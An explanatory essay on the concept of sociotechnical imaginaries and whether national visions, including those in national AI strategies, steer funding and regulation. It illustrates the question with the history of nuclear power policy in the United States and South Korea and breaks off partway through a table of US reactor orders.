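# National visions of technology and what AI strategies imagine: do stated visions steer funding, regulation and safety?

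## What a sociotechnical imaginary is

A sociotechnical imaginary is a group's shared picture of a desirable future that institutions uphold and that people expect science and technology to bring about. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. A plainer example comes from Rwanda, where Paul Kagame pictured, after the genocide, a country in which information technology would be the main source of jobs and wealth, and the state pursued that picture from the top down (Matthew Paskins, book review for the British Society for Literature and Science, 2017).

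A national AI strategy is a document that sets out a government's goals for AI and how it plans to reach them. Governments had published about 95 of these by the end of 2025. The exact count depends on how drafts are treated. Stanford University's AI institute maps strategies still in development separately on its page *Policy and Governance* (Stanford HAI). Finished strategies are concentrated in Europe, North America, East Asia and Australia, with some in Latin America and the Middle East. The total is still growing, especially among lower-income economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Whether a strategy expresses a sociotechnical imaginary or only lists measures depends on what the term covers.

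### Co-production and the forerunners

The concept comes from science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another. Scholars disagree about what the initials stand for, and some read them as "science, technology, and society", a usage commonly traced to the United States, as Pickersgill and Jasanoff (2018) discuss in *ST(&)S*.

Co-production, a central idea of the field, is the claim that social order is made together with knowledge and technology, and that neither simply causes the other. Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, offered it as an addition to the vocabulary of the social sciences. One example comes from Gabrielle Hecht's history of French nuclear power, which the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society summarises in *Imagined Social Collectives*. After the Second World War, French engineers built a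 gas-graphite reactor and presented it as distinctively French, producing a power system and a version of national identity together.

Co-production, the idea that people make technology and social order together, does not explain why they make one pairing rather than another. Imaginaries are meant to help explain why some visions of scientific and social order win support over others, according to *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* by the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society.

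Jasanoff and Kim drew on older theories of collective imagination. Benedict Anderson argued that a nation is an imagined community because its members think of themselves as one people, though most of them will never meet. Cornelius Castoriadis described the imaginary as a store of meanings, held by a society rather than by any individual, from which its members draw their sense of what is real and rational. Charles Taylor described a social imaginary as the common understanding, carried in images, stories and legends, that lets ordinary people act together and accept their arrangements as legitimate. Jasanoff complained that social theorists of this kind had written remarkably little about science, technology and built infrastructure.

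### The definitions of 2009 and 2015

Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling set out the first version of the concept, which was about nations, in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a research proposal for a project due to start in 2007. They observed that governments nearly everywhere had come to treat science as a driver of progress, while publics in different countries responded very differently to the same technologies. They opened with the case of Hwang Woo-Suk, a South Korean scientist who had fabricated his celebrated results on cloned human embryos. In one poll taken after the fraud was exposed, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans were still willing to give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology". The three scholars took this as a sign that Koreans understood the research through their hopes for the nation's economic future, whereas foreign observers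 dismissed it as nationalism.

*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) defines sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that can be seen in how a particular nation plans and carries out its projects in science and technology.

That tie to the nation was too tight, because companies, movements and professions also promote futures and organise people around them. In the introduction to *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2015), a volume she edited with Kim, Jasanoff therefore redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions draw on shared understandings of social life and social order, and their holders see that order as "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology". Under this definition, any organised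 group can have an imaginary. The volume has chapters on the agricultural company Syngenta, South Korean social movements and global health security, though Paskins notes that most of the others still follow national lines.

The 2015 definition also made the imaginary a vision that may or may not lead to a project, rather than something already reflected in projects, as it was in the 2009 definition. Only under the 2015 definition does it make sense to ask whether the vision changed the project.

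The later definition has five conditions. The vision must be collectively held. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's idea, however persuasive, does not count until other people adopt it and start working to make it real. The vision must also be institutionally stabilised, which in practice means that ministries, laws, budgets or courts sustain it after its first advocates have left. Jasanoff recommends studying legal disputes because judges' rulings often reproduce the dominant imaginary, as *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff* on the website Futures Garden explains.

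People must also perform the vision publicly, in speeches, demonstrations and ceremonies. When a public computer centre opened in Rwanda, schoolchildren sang and acted out a skit about how computers would transform their lives. (Performance in this sense is narrower than performativity, the power of a statement about the future to help bring that future about.) Those who hold the vision must find its future desirable and think it attainable through science and technology, which excludes utopias with no technical route to them and good societies that don't need research. The phrase "supportive of" means that the imagined society will in turn favour more science, so co-production is part of the definition.

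The definition leaves open how deeply an imaginary shapes people's thinking. Paskins points out that, for Taylor, some imaginaries change what anyone can imagine, so the rise of secularism altered the practices of religious people too, whether they liked it or not. Jasanoff and Kim give little indication whether theirs act at that level. The difference matters for AI strategies because a reader can find a surface vision in a single document, while a deep one would consist of assumptions that rival documents all share.

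### From origin to extension

Jasanoff traces imaginaries through four phases: origin, embedding, resistance and extension. One example in her volume is Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and imperialist. *Dreaming Ideas into the World*, a workshop note from Oxford's TORCH, recounts that at 24 he had a vision of bringing the "uncivilized world" under British rule. At its origin, this was one young man's fantasy. It became embedded when he and others tied it to tangible things, such as mines, farms and buildings that kept the races apart. Opponents resisted but failed to stop it, and by the twentieth century the vision had supplied the infrastructure of a racist state.

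Extension means carrying an established imaginary to a new place, which usually changes its content. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), the fullest survey of this literature, describes how three countries adopted supposedly the same model of innovation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In Britain it became a cluster confined to Cambridge University, meant to restore national leadership. Portuguese planners spread it across a nationwide network to catch up with richer countries, and Singapore used it to build global alliances that would make up for its small size.

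Imaginaries do not have to follow these phases in order. In Sweden, technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air won the backing of technical experts and some policymakers but never gained much hold in wider society, so the vision stayed half-formed. Other scholars want to add a fifth phase, decline, and to study what an abandoned imaginary leaves behind in landscapes and relationships.

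### Neighbouring ideas

Several older concepts cover nearby ground, and writers on AI policy often use them interchangeably.

An expectation is narrower than an imaginary. Scholars who study expectations define an expectation as a statement about what a technology will soon be able to do, which its promoters use to attract attention, justify investment and recruit allies. German industry's campaign for "Industry 4.0", the networked factory, contained both. The expectations were trade associations' claims to their members about what the technology would do for their production lines. Hendriks and colleagues treat the campaign's broader picture of Germany's industrial future and of social progress as the imaginary.

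The STS scholar Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for a picture of the future that a small group, such as a firm or a research community, promotes and that others do not yet widely share. Some vanguard visions grow into imaginaries, but many do not.

Myth is harder to separate from an imaginary. In *From Here to Banality*, Mosco (2002) uses the word for "living transcendent stories" that help people cope with life's contradictions, rather than for falsehoods. His evidence is that different technologies attracted similar promises. In 1858 the British ambassador toasted the transatlantic telegraph for "promoting peace and harmony throughout the world", and some decades later the president of General Electric saw radio as a means to "perpetual peace on earth". In his later book on cyberspace, Mosco adopted the idea that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead",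 which the Institute for the Future (IFTF) quotes in its post *The Digital Sublime*. Wegenstein notes in a review, also titled *The Digital Sublime*, that he also followed Roland Barthes in treating myth as speech that hides political conflict. An imaginary belongs to a particular time and culture and is sustained by institutions, whereas a myth can recur with one technology after another without institutional support. The same story can be both, and Mosco insists that myths have consequences for communication policy.

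A policy frame defines a problem in a way that makes certain remedies look natural. Calling unsafe software a consumer protection problem is one example. The Harvard Program distinguishes imaginaries from frames and policy agendas because imaginaries are less explicit, less tied to one issue, less directed at a goal and less politically accountable. The belief that a great nation leads in software is closer to an imaginary.

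Jasanoff also distinguishes imaginaries from ideologies and plans. The differences seem to follow from the definition. An ideology is a general system of political belief and need not involve technology or any particular future; liberals and socialists can both hope for a nation made rich by computers. A plan has targets, deadlines and a budget, and officials can complete or cancel it. A national AI strategy is a plan in this sense. It may rest on an imaginary and help to perform one, but its existence does not prove that anyone beyond its drafters shares its vision.

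### Hard cases

The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society includes John F. Kennedy's speech on going to the moon among its study materials, since such speeches project an idea of the American nation along with a technical goal. If no agency had followed it up, the speech would still have been a public performance, and perhaps an echo of what many Americans believed, but it would have failed the institutional condition. A careful analyst would then treat it only as possible evidence of an imaginary. In practice, scholars are less strict. The same materials include the European Union's Lisbon Agenda of 2000, a promise to become the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy, although Jasanoff and colleagues themselves reported a growing suspicion in Europe that the agenda was "largely rhetorical".

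An essay by a company chief states a personal vision, or a vanguard vision if the firm's leadership shares it. Individuals cannot have imaginaries, but companies can, and the Harvard Program names IBM and Apple among the institutions that do. The chief's vision becomes part of the company's imaginary when staff organise their work around it. It becomes part of a nation's imaginary only when people well outside the company take it up and public institutions support it.

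A strategy that a new government drops after an election is harder to classify. In 2025 the Trump administration rolled back most of the Biden-era AI safety rules and turned towards infrastructure and global competition, while individual states became the main regulators, according to the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026). One could conclude that the vision behind the rules was never stable enough to count as an imaginary, since it lapsed with its sponsors. Alternatively, the rules may have been only a policy agenda, and a deeper picture of American leadership through technology survived the change of president. The second interpretation may well be right, but making a habit of it is dangerous, because anyone who can always appeal to a deeper layer will never find an imaginary that failed. The remedy is to name the imaginary, and the institutions that are supposed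 to uphold it, before looking at what changed after the election.

Jasanoff deliberately defined sociotechnical imaginaries as visions of desirable futures, on the view that efforts to build new technology start from hopes of progress even where anxieties come with them. Yet *Methodological Pointers*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, also directs researchers to dystopias such as *Frankenstein*, which still gives new fears their names ("Frankenfoods"), and *Godzilla*, which helped define postwar images of nuclear catastrophe. *Dreamscapes of Modernity* has a chapter on how Austria came to define itself partly by keeping technologies out, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires progress through technology. The most defensible reading is that a shared picture of safety from the thing feared can qualify as an imaginary, but the fear alone does not.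 A government's worry that AI might escape human control would then count only if its institutions also work towards a future in which science has made AI safe.

### Two objections

The sociologist Mark Carrigan accepts that imagined futures are a real part of social life, but he doubts researchers' claims to have found a particular imaginary. In *The voyages of concepts*, he points out that a vision can be widely shared with no institution behind it, or well funded but hardly shared. If each condition varies independently, two visions that are both called imaginaries may have little in common. He also suspects that the requirement that a community adopt the vision is circular, because we call a vision communal on the grounds that it has spread and so can't use its being communal to explain why it spread.

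The Harvard Program partly answers the first point by arguing that useful concepts stretch. Democracy in Periclean Athens was very different from democracy in the United States of 1787, yet the word is useful for both. That is fair, but it helps only if scholars report how far each condition holds in each case, and few do so when they call something an imaginary. The defence on the second point is better. An outsider can check whether people have started working to make a vision real, and doesn't first have to decide that the vision is communal.

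The policy theorist Carol Bacchi objects to the word "collective", asking which collective is doing the imagining when Jasanoff and Kim write of "the American sociotechnical imagination". She traces the related idea of a single American political culture to the 1920s, when it appealed as a way to ease worries about strikes, riots and protests. She argues that a concept with this history may hide dissent. Bacchi also finds that tensions within any one imaginary tend to go unexamined, even though Jasanoff allows for several in one society. Carrigan makes the same complaint.

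Three education and policy researchers, Svea Kiesewetter, Lina Rahm and Johanna Tangnäs, replied to Bacchi on the same page. They note that tension arises in every one of Jasanoff's phases and propose reading "collectively imagined" as "often represented as". They also concede that studies have concentrated on politicians and other elites. Their proposal saves the concept but limits it, because a claim about what a nation believes becomes a claim about what its documents and leaders present. That limit is worth accepting in research on AI strategies, where the evidence consists largely of government texts, because the Harvard Program itself warns that official texts tend to favour the imaginations of elites.

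### What scholars have done with the concept

Hendriks and colleagues began with 1,823 publications that cited the founding works up to December 2021. They narrowed these to 306 peer-reviewed articles in English that made real use of the idea. The articles appeared in 150 journals, 105 of which had published only one. From 2019, more than 50 articles appeared each year. Energy was the most common subject, especially nuclear power, and another group of articles covered data, AI and the internet. Most of the studies looked at visions from the 2000s and 2010s, and fewer than ten examined historical ones. The review therefore offers little evidence about what becomes of a vision over several decades. Because it ends in 2021, it also misses everything written after the release of ChatGPT.

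The larger gap concerns the effects of imaginaries. Although the concept was meant to connect visions with policy, Hendriks and colleagues list the consequences of dominant imaginaries for policymaking among the subjects that still need work after more than a decade of research. This is probably partly because most of this scholarship interprets meanings, and its comparisons between countries do not necessarily try to establish causes that would hold across cases. Jasanoff and Kim wrote in 2013, in a passage that Bacchi quotes, that imaginaries are "never strictly determinative of policy outcomes" but help shape how societies respond to innovation. They did not say how much imaginaries shape those responses or how to measure this influence.

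## What it would mean for a vision to steer policy

A vision steers a policy if a different vision, with all else the same, would have led to a different policy. A popular vision doesn't necessarily do this, because a government can repeat it often and still pass the budget it would have passed without it. A vision can steer a policy without being its only cause. For example, a treasury may fix how much a country spends on computing research while the vision determines which laboratories get the money. Anyone who claims that a vision steered a policy therefore has to specify whether it affected the policy's size, form or timing.

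### The steering argument

The claim that a vision steered a policy rests on four premises:

1. A researcher can identify the vision without using the policy as evidence for it.
2. The vision existed before officials settled on the policy.
3. Officials used the vision in choosing.
4. Without the vision, they would have chosen something else.

Separating a vision from the policy it may steer is hard because a sociotechnical imaginary must by definition have institutions behind it. In *The governance of sociotechnical transformations to sustainability*, Beck, Jasanoff and colleagues (2021) say institutions take up a vision by, among other things, allocating resources and setting research priorities. But if a research budget is the proof that an imaginary exists, the imaginary can't also explain the budget. The problem is worse for AI strategies, which Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking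 AI into Being*, call a hybrid of policy and discourse. One document may contain both the imagined future and the spending meant to reach it. A partial remedy is to take the vision from earlier speeches, party programmes or popular books, and the policy from budgets and statutes.

The main objection to the claim that the vision came first is that visions grow out of earlier policies. Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026) observe in *Interrogating the imaginary turn*, their review of research on technology and war, that people imagine the future from their experience of the present and their reading of the past. People in a country that has run reactors for forty years will probably picture a nuclear future. A history that starts with a minister's speech, rather than with the first reactor, would make the vision seem to come first. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing one decision and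 asking which visions were circulating before officials made it.

It is hard to tell from public documents whether officials used the vision, because these documents contain justifications more often than officials' actual reasons. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, governments use imaginaries both as ends of policy and "as instruments of legitimation". An official who wants a programme for some other reason therefore has a strong incentive to quote the national vision. Officials may also use the vision without mentioning it, because much of an imaginary is tacit, which is why the Harvard Program recommends interviews and direct observation. Minutes and early drafts are better evidence than speeches, though officials can also be wrong about their own motives.

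The last premise is the hardest to establish, since nobody can observe the same country without the vision. Suppose a minister funds a chip factory because of a sincere belief that AI will restore the nation's greatness, but the chip industry was strong enough to win the same subsidy from any minister. The vision was then the minister's reason, but it did not steer the policy. Some philosophers would still call the belief a cause, but the stricter test of whether a different vision would have led to a different factory, or to none, is more useful here.

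### How a vision could change a decision

Most of the proposed mechanisms are forms of performativity, in which a statement about the future helps to make itself true. In the simplest, a vision makes some projects fundable. A ministry announces a theme, reviewers favour proposals that fit it, and researchers rewrite their plans. Jasanoff and Simmet (2021), in *Renewing the Future*, describe a development organisation in Senegal whose staff worked with local officials to win a €1,000,000 European grant. "We can work on climate change," said one supervisor, and the group planned to install solar lamps on an empty lot littered with plastic and bottles. The funder's picture of a sustainable future seems to have affected what they proposed. In other cases applicants relabel their projects to fit the vision but do the same work.

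A vision can also coordinate what firms and agencies expect of each other. For example, a university may train chip engineers only if it expects a factory to hire them, while a company may build the factory only if it expects to find engineers. Each may wait for the other indefinitely. If a government announces a future in chipmaking and both believe it, the university trains the engineers and the company builds the factory. Beck and colleagues explain that the sociologist Jens Beckert calls such beliefs "fictional expectations" because people act as if the imagined future were coming. The mechanism fails if people do not believe the announcement, or if the factory would lose money even with plenty of engineers.

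Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who study expectations about technology, described in 1998 how a promise can become an obligation. In a passage that Bareis and Katzenbach quote, an option is first labelled a technical promise, then treated as "a requirement to be achieved", and finally as a necessity that technologists must work on and others must support. In AI policy, for example, an adviser might suggest that the country could lead in medical AI. Once the government adopts this as a goal, the health ministry has to report progress towards it, and a hospital that declines to take part has to explain why. This can happen without anyone deciding that medical AI should take priority over nurses. Bareis and Katzenbach add that politicians stake their reputations on such promises, so abandoning one hurts them politically even when the technology disappoints.

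The remaining mechanism is that a vision can hide alternatives. Jasanoff and Simmet argue that sustainability has come to mean renewable energy, so that switching fuels seems to be all that is needed. In 2020 they visited the Pavagada solar park in southern India, which covers 53 square kilometres and has a capacity of about two gigawatts. Shepherds who had grazed flocks on the land without owning it had lost access, and men in a nearby village said they had been forced into bad bargains over their fields. A former farmer who now guarded the park was content with 25 years of fixed income. Jasanoff and Simmet conclude that planners had stopped seeing how people there already lived renewably. They may be right, but the case has no comparison. A government that had no vision of sustainability and wanted only cheap electricity might have built the same park on the same arid land.

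Scholars also use "performativity" in another sense, following the philosopher Judith Butler, in which people produce an identity by performing it repeatedly. In this sense, performing a national vision helps make the nation. Bacchi (2022), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR*, doesn't declare either usage correct, but asks researchers to say which tradition they draw on and exactly what makes up the imaginary they describe. The difference matters for the steering argument because a ceremony can help make a nation in Butler's sense without changing funding.

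### Lock-in

These mechanisms can end in lock-in, where past choices make a path expensive to leave even if another would now be preferred. Suppose a government chooses a reactor design that will cost 10 billion to complete, although another design would work equally well and cost 7 billion. After the government has spent 6 billion, a new minister who cares nothing for the original vision reviews the project. Finishing it will cost another 4 billion, while starting again with the cheaper design would cost 7 billion, so the minister finishes it. The vision may have determined the first decision, but the remaining costs explain the second, and a researcher who studied only the second would find no evidence of the vision's influence.

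Besides money already spent, lock-in comes from engineers training on one design, suppliers retooling for it, and regulators writing rules that assume it. Shared expectations can have the same effect before anyone has built much, since each firm that plans around a technology gives the others another reason to do so. Beck and colleagues note that visions of change can protect an existing path. A government that promises to capture carbon dioxide in the future has an argument for running coal plants now. They also cite case studies in which a new vision helped to break a lock-in by drawing fossil fuel companies into a coalition for renewables.

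Bareis and Katzenbach apply the idea to AI. In their abstract they write that strategies backed by large investments "yield a performative lock-in function", but in the body of the article they say only that path dependence might lead to lock-in later. Their evidence supports the more cautious claim. They read strategy documents from four countries, dating mostly from 2017 to 2020, which was too early to observe whether governments found their chosen paths hard to leave. They also report that governments revise or even drop such strategies, which suggests that publication alone does not lock a country in.

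### Rival explanations

A rival explanation is a cause other than the vision that could account for the same policy. The most obvious is material interest. Scholars often cite different national visions to explain why Britain kept backing nuclear power while Germany turned to renewables. Yet Beck and colleagues themselves describe British nuclear policy as focused on maintaining an industrial base that the military needs. If the navy needs reactor engineers, British officials have a reason to support civil reactors under almost any vision of the future.

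Officials may also make a decision for reasons of cost or party advantage and then look for a vision to justify it. This explanation is weaker than it appears for programmes that last, because the justification can constrain later decisions. A government that defended a computing programme as a way to achieve national independence will find it awkward to buy the next generation of machines abroad. The vision would then have some influence on that later decision, even though it had none on the original one.

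A shock can change both a vision and a policy without either causing the other. According to Beck and colleagues, the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima triggered Germany's turn to renewables, and a national culture of risk regulation and an energetic environmental movement made it possible. The accidents can explain the timing of the German decision, but not by themselves why Germany and Britain diverged, because Britons watched the same accidents. A shared vision could explain the difference, but so could the strength of the German environmental movement.

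Physical and budget limits can also make a vision appear to steer policy when it doesn't. A small country with few data centres may announce that its future lies in practical applications of AI and then fund them. It could hardly have afforded to train the largest models, so a shortage of money explains both the policy and the modest vision.

The last rival explanation is copying. Governments imitate each other, sometimes down to the wording, which makes their policies similar whether or not their citizens share a picture of the future. Jasanoff and Simmet mention a study that used imaginaries to explain why London, Hong Kong and San Francisco have similar plans for cleaner air. But the plans would also be similar if city officials had read each other's. Copying explains differences less well. Britain, Portugal and Singapore each built something different from the MIT model, and local visions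 are one possible cause, along with the countries' differences in size and wealth.

### The dispute over causes within STS

Many STS scholars would object to the four premises as a whole. Jasanoff and Simmet complain that energy researchers treat imaginaries as "exogenous, independent variables", meaning ready-made outside causes that push a country towards a particular energy system. They see imaginaries as, if anything, dependent variables, or outcomes. In their view, people piece imaginaries together from memories, images and habits, and scholars should find out how a given one came to seem natural. Beck and colleagues, including Jasanoff, likewise hold that a vision is part of a project from the start and helps make it seem worth doing. The Harvard Program accordingly recommends comparing societies more to expose what each takes for granted, including the idea of the nation itself, than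 to find general causes.

This reply is partly right, because an analyst who writes that "the German imaginary" caused the German policy has often just named the policy again. But "dependent" and "independent" describe the role something plays in a question, and the same thing can be dependent in one question and independent in another. The price of wheat depends on last year's harvest and affects what farmers plant this year. An imaginary can likewise be a product of earlier policies and a cause of later ones. Co-production is compatible with this if it happens in steps that a historian can date.

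Defenders of this reply also concede more than they acknowledge. If no one can separate the vision from the policy, no one can say that a different vision would have produced a different policy, and the defenders must drop the claim that visions steer budgets. Yet Beck and colleagues also write that imaginaries "bring material projects into being", and the Harvard Program presents them as helping to explain why some visions of social order win support over others. On any ordinary reading, these are causal claims. Scholars who make such claims about a case take on the burden of proof, and they can't avoid it by also declining to make causal claims about that case.

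Research on imaginaries can be read more charitably as an attempt to explain what people had to believe before a policy could occur to them. Biegon and colleagues report that researchers in this field tend to ask such "how-possible" questions rather than test hypotheses about causal impact. For example, no government could have paid for an entry in an "AI race" until its officials saw AI as a contest between nations. Knowing this helps us assess the last of the four premises but doesn't settle it, because the same officials might have spent the same money on the same laboratories in the name of economic growth.

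Even scholars who favour the concept of imaginaries want it better defined. In a 2020 editorial for *Social Studies of Science*, the journal's editor, Sergio Sismondo, asked for stability. Rudek (2021), in *Capturing the invisible*, takes this to mean a concept clear and coherent enough to show how imaginaries could shape choices and actions. Rudek reviewed 135 abstracts and then 43 articles on energy in detail, and lists as open questions how imaginaries become performative and how to measure this. Five years later, Biegon and colleagues found no consensus in security studies on how to judge the different methods. When a reviewer asked Jasanoff and Simmet to consider the weaknesses of the approach, however, they answered in a footnote that interpretive concepts are not easily classed as strong or weak, but either illuminate something or do not. That standard is too low for the claim that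 visions steer policy, because two incompatible accounts of one policy can both be illuminating.

### Five tests

No single observation can establish that a vision steers policy, but five tests can make that conclusion more or less likely. Each test rules out some rival explanations better than it does others.

The timing test is whether the vision was on record before the decision. If it was, it is less likely to be a justification made after the fact. Publication dates can mislead, though, because a strategy published in March may describe a budget that ministries agreed the previous autumn. The same shock can also produce a vision one year and a policy the next, even if the vision didn't influence the policy.

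Specificity means that the policy matches the vision in details that rival explanations would not predict. Nearly every explanation predicts that a rich country will spend more on AI, so the spending alone is weak evidence that the country's vision shaped its policy. The evidence is much stronger if a government has long pictured machines caring for old people and then funds care robots ahead of the military and industrial uses that its largest firms are lobbying for. Even then, the government might have copied other countries, so someone would need to check what those countries funded.

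The best test of whether a vision, rather than material interests, steers policy is whether a government keeps to it when a cheaper option is available or powerful firms object. If it does, the vision has some influence. The researcher has to measure what the government gives up at the time of the decision. In the reactor example, the second minister was only saving money by spending 4 billion on a design that nobody would have chosen afresh, though the decision looks like commitment to the vision.

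The case closest to the definition of steering is one in which the vision changes while other conditions stay the same, usually after a change of government. If a new cabinet with a different vision inherits the same firms, budget and technology, and policy then moves toward that vision, steering is plausible. If policy stays the same, the old vision probably had little effect, unless lock-in was by then keeping the policy in place. The comparison is imperfect because a new government usually brings new donors and allies as well as a new vision.

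Cross-country studies compare places with similar conditions and different visions. They deal well with shocks that affect every country in the comparison, but no two countries differ only in their visions. Britain and Germany, for example, are both rich democracies, but only Britain has nuclear submarines.

### Difference-in-differences

When the outcome is a number, researchers can make the comparison more exact with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in places that adopted a policy and subtract the change over the same period in places that did not.

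Suppose that country A publishes an AI strategy and country B does not. Both produce 100 AI patents in the year before. Three years later A produces 120 and B produces 130. The estimated effect of the strategy is

(120 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 20 − 30 = −10.

A's annual patents rose by 20 after its strategy, while B's rose by 30 without one. If A would have gained as many as B without the strategy, the strategy reduced A's patents by 10 a year, even though its government could truthfully announce that they rose by a fifth. The method also works when the countries start from different levels. If B had gone from 80 to 110, A would be ahead at the end, but the estimate would still be minus 10.

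The result depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that A's output would have grown by as much as B's if A had published no strategy. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can see whether output grew by similar amounts in both countries in the years before the strategy. The assumption fails if A wrote its strategy because its research was already falling behind, since the minus 10 would then include that earlier decline. It also fails if a large technology company happened to open a laboratory in B. Spillovers are another problem, because if B's firms read A's strategy and invested more in response, B no longer shows what happens without a strategy.

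Even a sound estimate would measure only the effect of the strategy as a whole. A's strategy might have combined a vision of national leadership with a tax credit for research, and the estimate would not separate their effects. To isolate the effect of the vision, a researcher would need to compare countries that adopted nearly the same measures in pursuit of different visions.

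## Atomic energy in the United States and South Korea

American utilities ordered no reactors for almost thirty years after 1978, while South Korea, which had learned the technology from American companies, kept building them. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim argue that the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that needed "containment" because it might run out of control. The South Korean state pursued "atoms for development", meaning nuclear power as a way to make the nation rich and modern. In their account, these visions shaped the two countries' very different responses to anti-nuclear movements and to the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986.

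A country can respond to a reactor accident by adding a safety rule or by deciding to stop building reactors. These responses need separate treatment because a national vision could easily affect how a country regulates reactors without affecting how many it builds.

### Containment in American law

President Dwight Eisenhower presented the American vision to the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in electricity, farming and medicine. The plan would both spread the technology and control it, since uranium held by the agency couldn't go into bombs. The speech came too late to explain the start of American nuclear power, because the government had announced the country's first commercial reactor, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, that October.

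By 1957 private insurers offered only about $60 million of cover per reactor for a serious accident, and manufacturers were unwilling to build without more. In that year's Price-Anderson Act, Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Jasanoff and Kim, in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and National Energy Policies*, describe American energy policy as privatising benefits while nationalising risks. That description fits the 1957 act well but later policy less well, because Congress went on to make reactor owners insure one another. By the early 2000s each site had to carry $300 million of its own insurance, and total cover had reached about $10 billion. The insurers' refusal to offer more cover is enough to explain why Congress acted in 1957, so the act is weak evidence that a national vision steered Congress.

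In 1978 the US Supreme Court upheld the cap on liability for nuclear accidents, which residents near planned reactors in the Carolinas had challenged. The same year, in a case about the Vermont Yankee plant, it told lower courts not to demand more elaborate hearings from the nuclear regulator than the law required. In 1983 it let the regulator assume, when licensing reactors, that buried waste would not leak. That year it also ruled against People Against Nuclear Energy, a group of residents near Three Mile Island who wanted the regulator to consider their psychological distress before letting the undamaged reactor there restart. The court held that environmental law did not cover harm caused by the fear of an accident.

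These rulings left the risks of nuclear power to official experts and kept public fear out of the decision, which is close to what Jasanoff and Kim mean by a responsible regulator. But American judges were deferring to agencies on many subjects at the time, and in 1984 the Supreme Court made deference a general rule in a case about air pollution. States could also restrict nuclear power. In 1976 California banned new reactors until someone solved the problem of nuclear waste, and the Supreme Court let the ban stand.

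In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for a permanent repository for used commercial nuclear fuel. Nevada fought the decision, the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, and the country still has no such repository. *Containing the Atom* contrasts this with a repository for military waste in New Mexico, which the Department of Energy planned without having to placate the public and opened in 1999. Even there, the department is designing permanent markers to stop people in the distant future from digging into the site by accident. A vision of containment probably made Yucca Mountain harder to open, because when a government promises complete containment, opponents can demand proof that no site can provide. Nevada's politicians would have had good reasons to refuse the waste even without that promise.

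### Atoms for development

South Korea's vision was on record well before its reactors were built. In January 1947 *Donga-ilbo*, one of the country's most influential newspapers, ran a series of columns titled "Scientific Design for Reconstructing the Fatherland". Syngman Rhee, the first president, addressed an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul in 1956. His motives were mixed, because a year later he asked the physicist Yoon Se-Won whether South Korea could build atomic bombs. Park Chung Hee, who ruled from 1961 to 1979, used science to promote economic growth. In 1972 he issued an authoritarian constitution to extend his rule. It gave the vision an unusually firm institutional basis, with an article that committed the state to promoting science and technology for the sake of the national economy.

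South Korea bought its first reactor, Kori 1, complete from the American manufacturer Westinghouse and opened it in 1978. In later contracts the government required foreign suppliers to teach Korean firms to design and build the plants themselves, and by the 1990s those firms were building the Korean Standard Nuclear Plant, a model adapted from an American design. An international consortium then agreed to supply two of these reactors to North Korea in return for a freeze on its weapons programme. According to *Containing the Atom*, even many South Korean activists who opposed nuclear power, or sympathised with its opponents, welcomed the plan. Their support is perhaps the best evidence that the vision was collective, because they had no stake in the industry's success.

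Liability rules offer further evidence, mainly from later years, because a government intent on development might well accept less protection for accident victims. In 1975 South Korea capped a reactor operator's liability at 3 billion won, or US$6.2 million, when the American limit was $560 million. The American economy was then nearly 80 times as large as South Korea's, so the two caps were similar relative to national income. South Korea raised its cap to 6 billion won in 1987 and to 50 billion won, about US$40 million, in 2001. By then the American economy was only about 20 times as large, but American cover was about 250 times as large. South Korea had become rich enough to give victims much more protection, but its government did not do so.

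Nuclear waste caused the most serious conflict. In 2003 the government chose an island in Buan, a rural county in the south-west, as a repository site after the county head volunteered it. Residents protested for months and rejected the plan by a large majority in an unofficial vote in 2004, and the government dropped it. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries*, a study of what nuclear experts, environmental activists and residents said about the dispute between 2003 and 2005, concludes that the residents shared and publicly expressed their own picture of a good society, but that it never spread to the rest of the nation.

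The government then offered whichever region would take the waste a subsidy of US$300 million, annual fees of US$8.5 million and the headquarters of the state nuclear company. Voters in Gyeongju accepted in 2005. *The contested politics of the Asian atom* (Park and Sovacool, 2023) uses Gyeongju as one of four sites to study how nuclear facilities tend to end up in remote and economically marginal places. Money, rather than the national vision, seems to have persuaded the people who would live beside the waste, and governments without any such vision also pay communities to accept unpopular facilities. Bacchi's question of which collective does the imagining is relevant here, since the people of Buan belonged to the nation that supposedly held this vision.

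### Reactors before and after the accidents

If the American response to Three Mile Island ended the country's nuclear expansion, reactor orders should have fallen after March 1979. The figures below come from the *Annual Energy Review 2003* of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which compiles official energy statistics for the United States.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licences issued | Nuclear share of US electricity at end of period |
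|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1971 | 138 | 0 | 28 | 2.4% |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 | 36 | 6.1% |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 17 | 12.5% |
| 1979–1990 | 0 | 68 | 49 | 19.0% |
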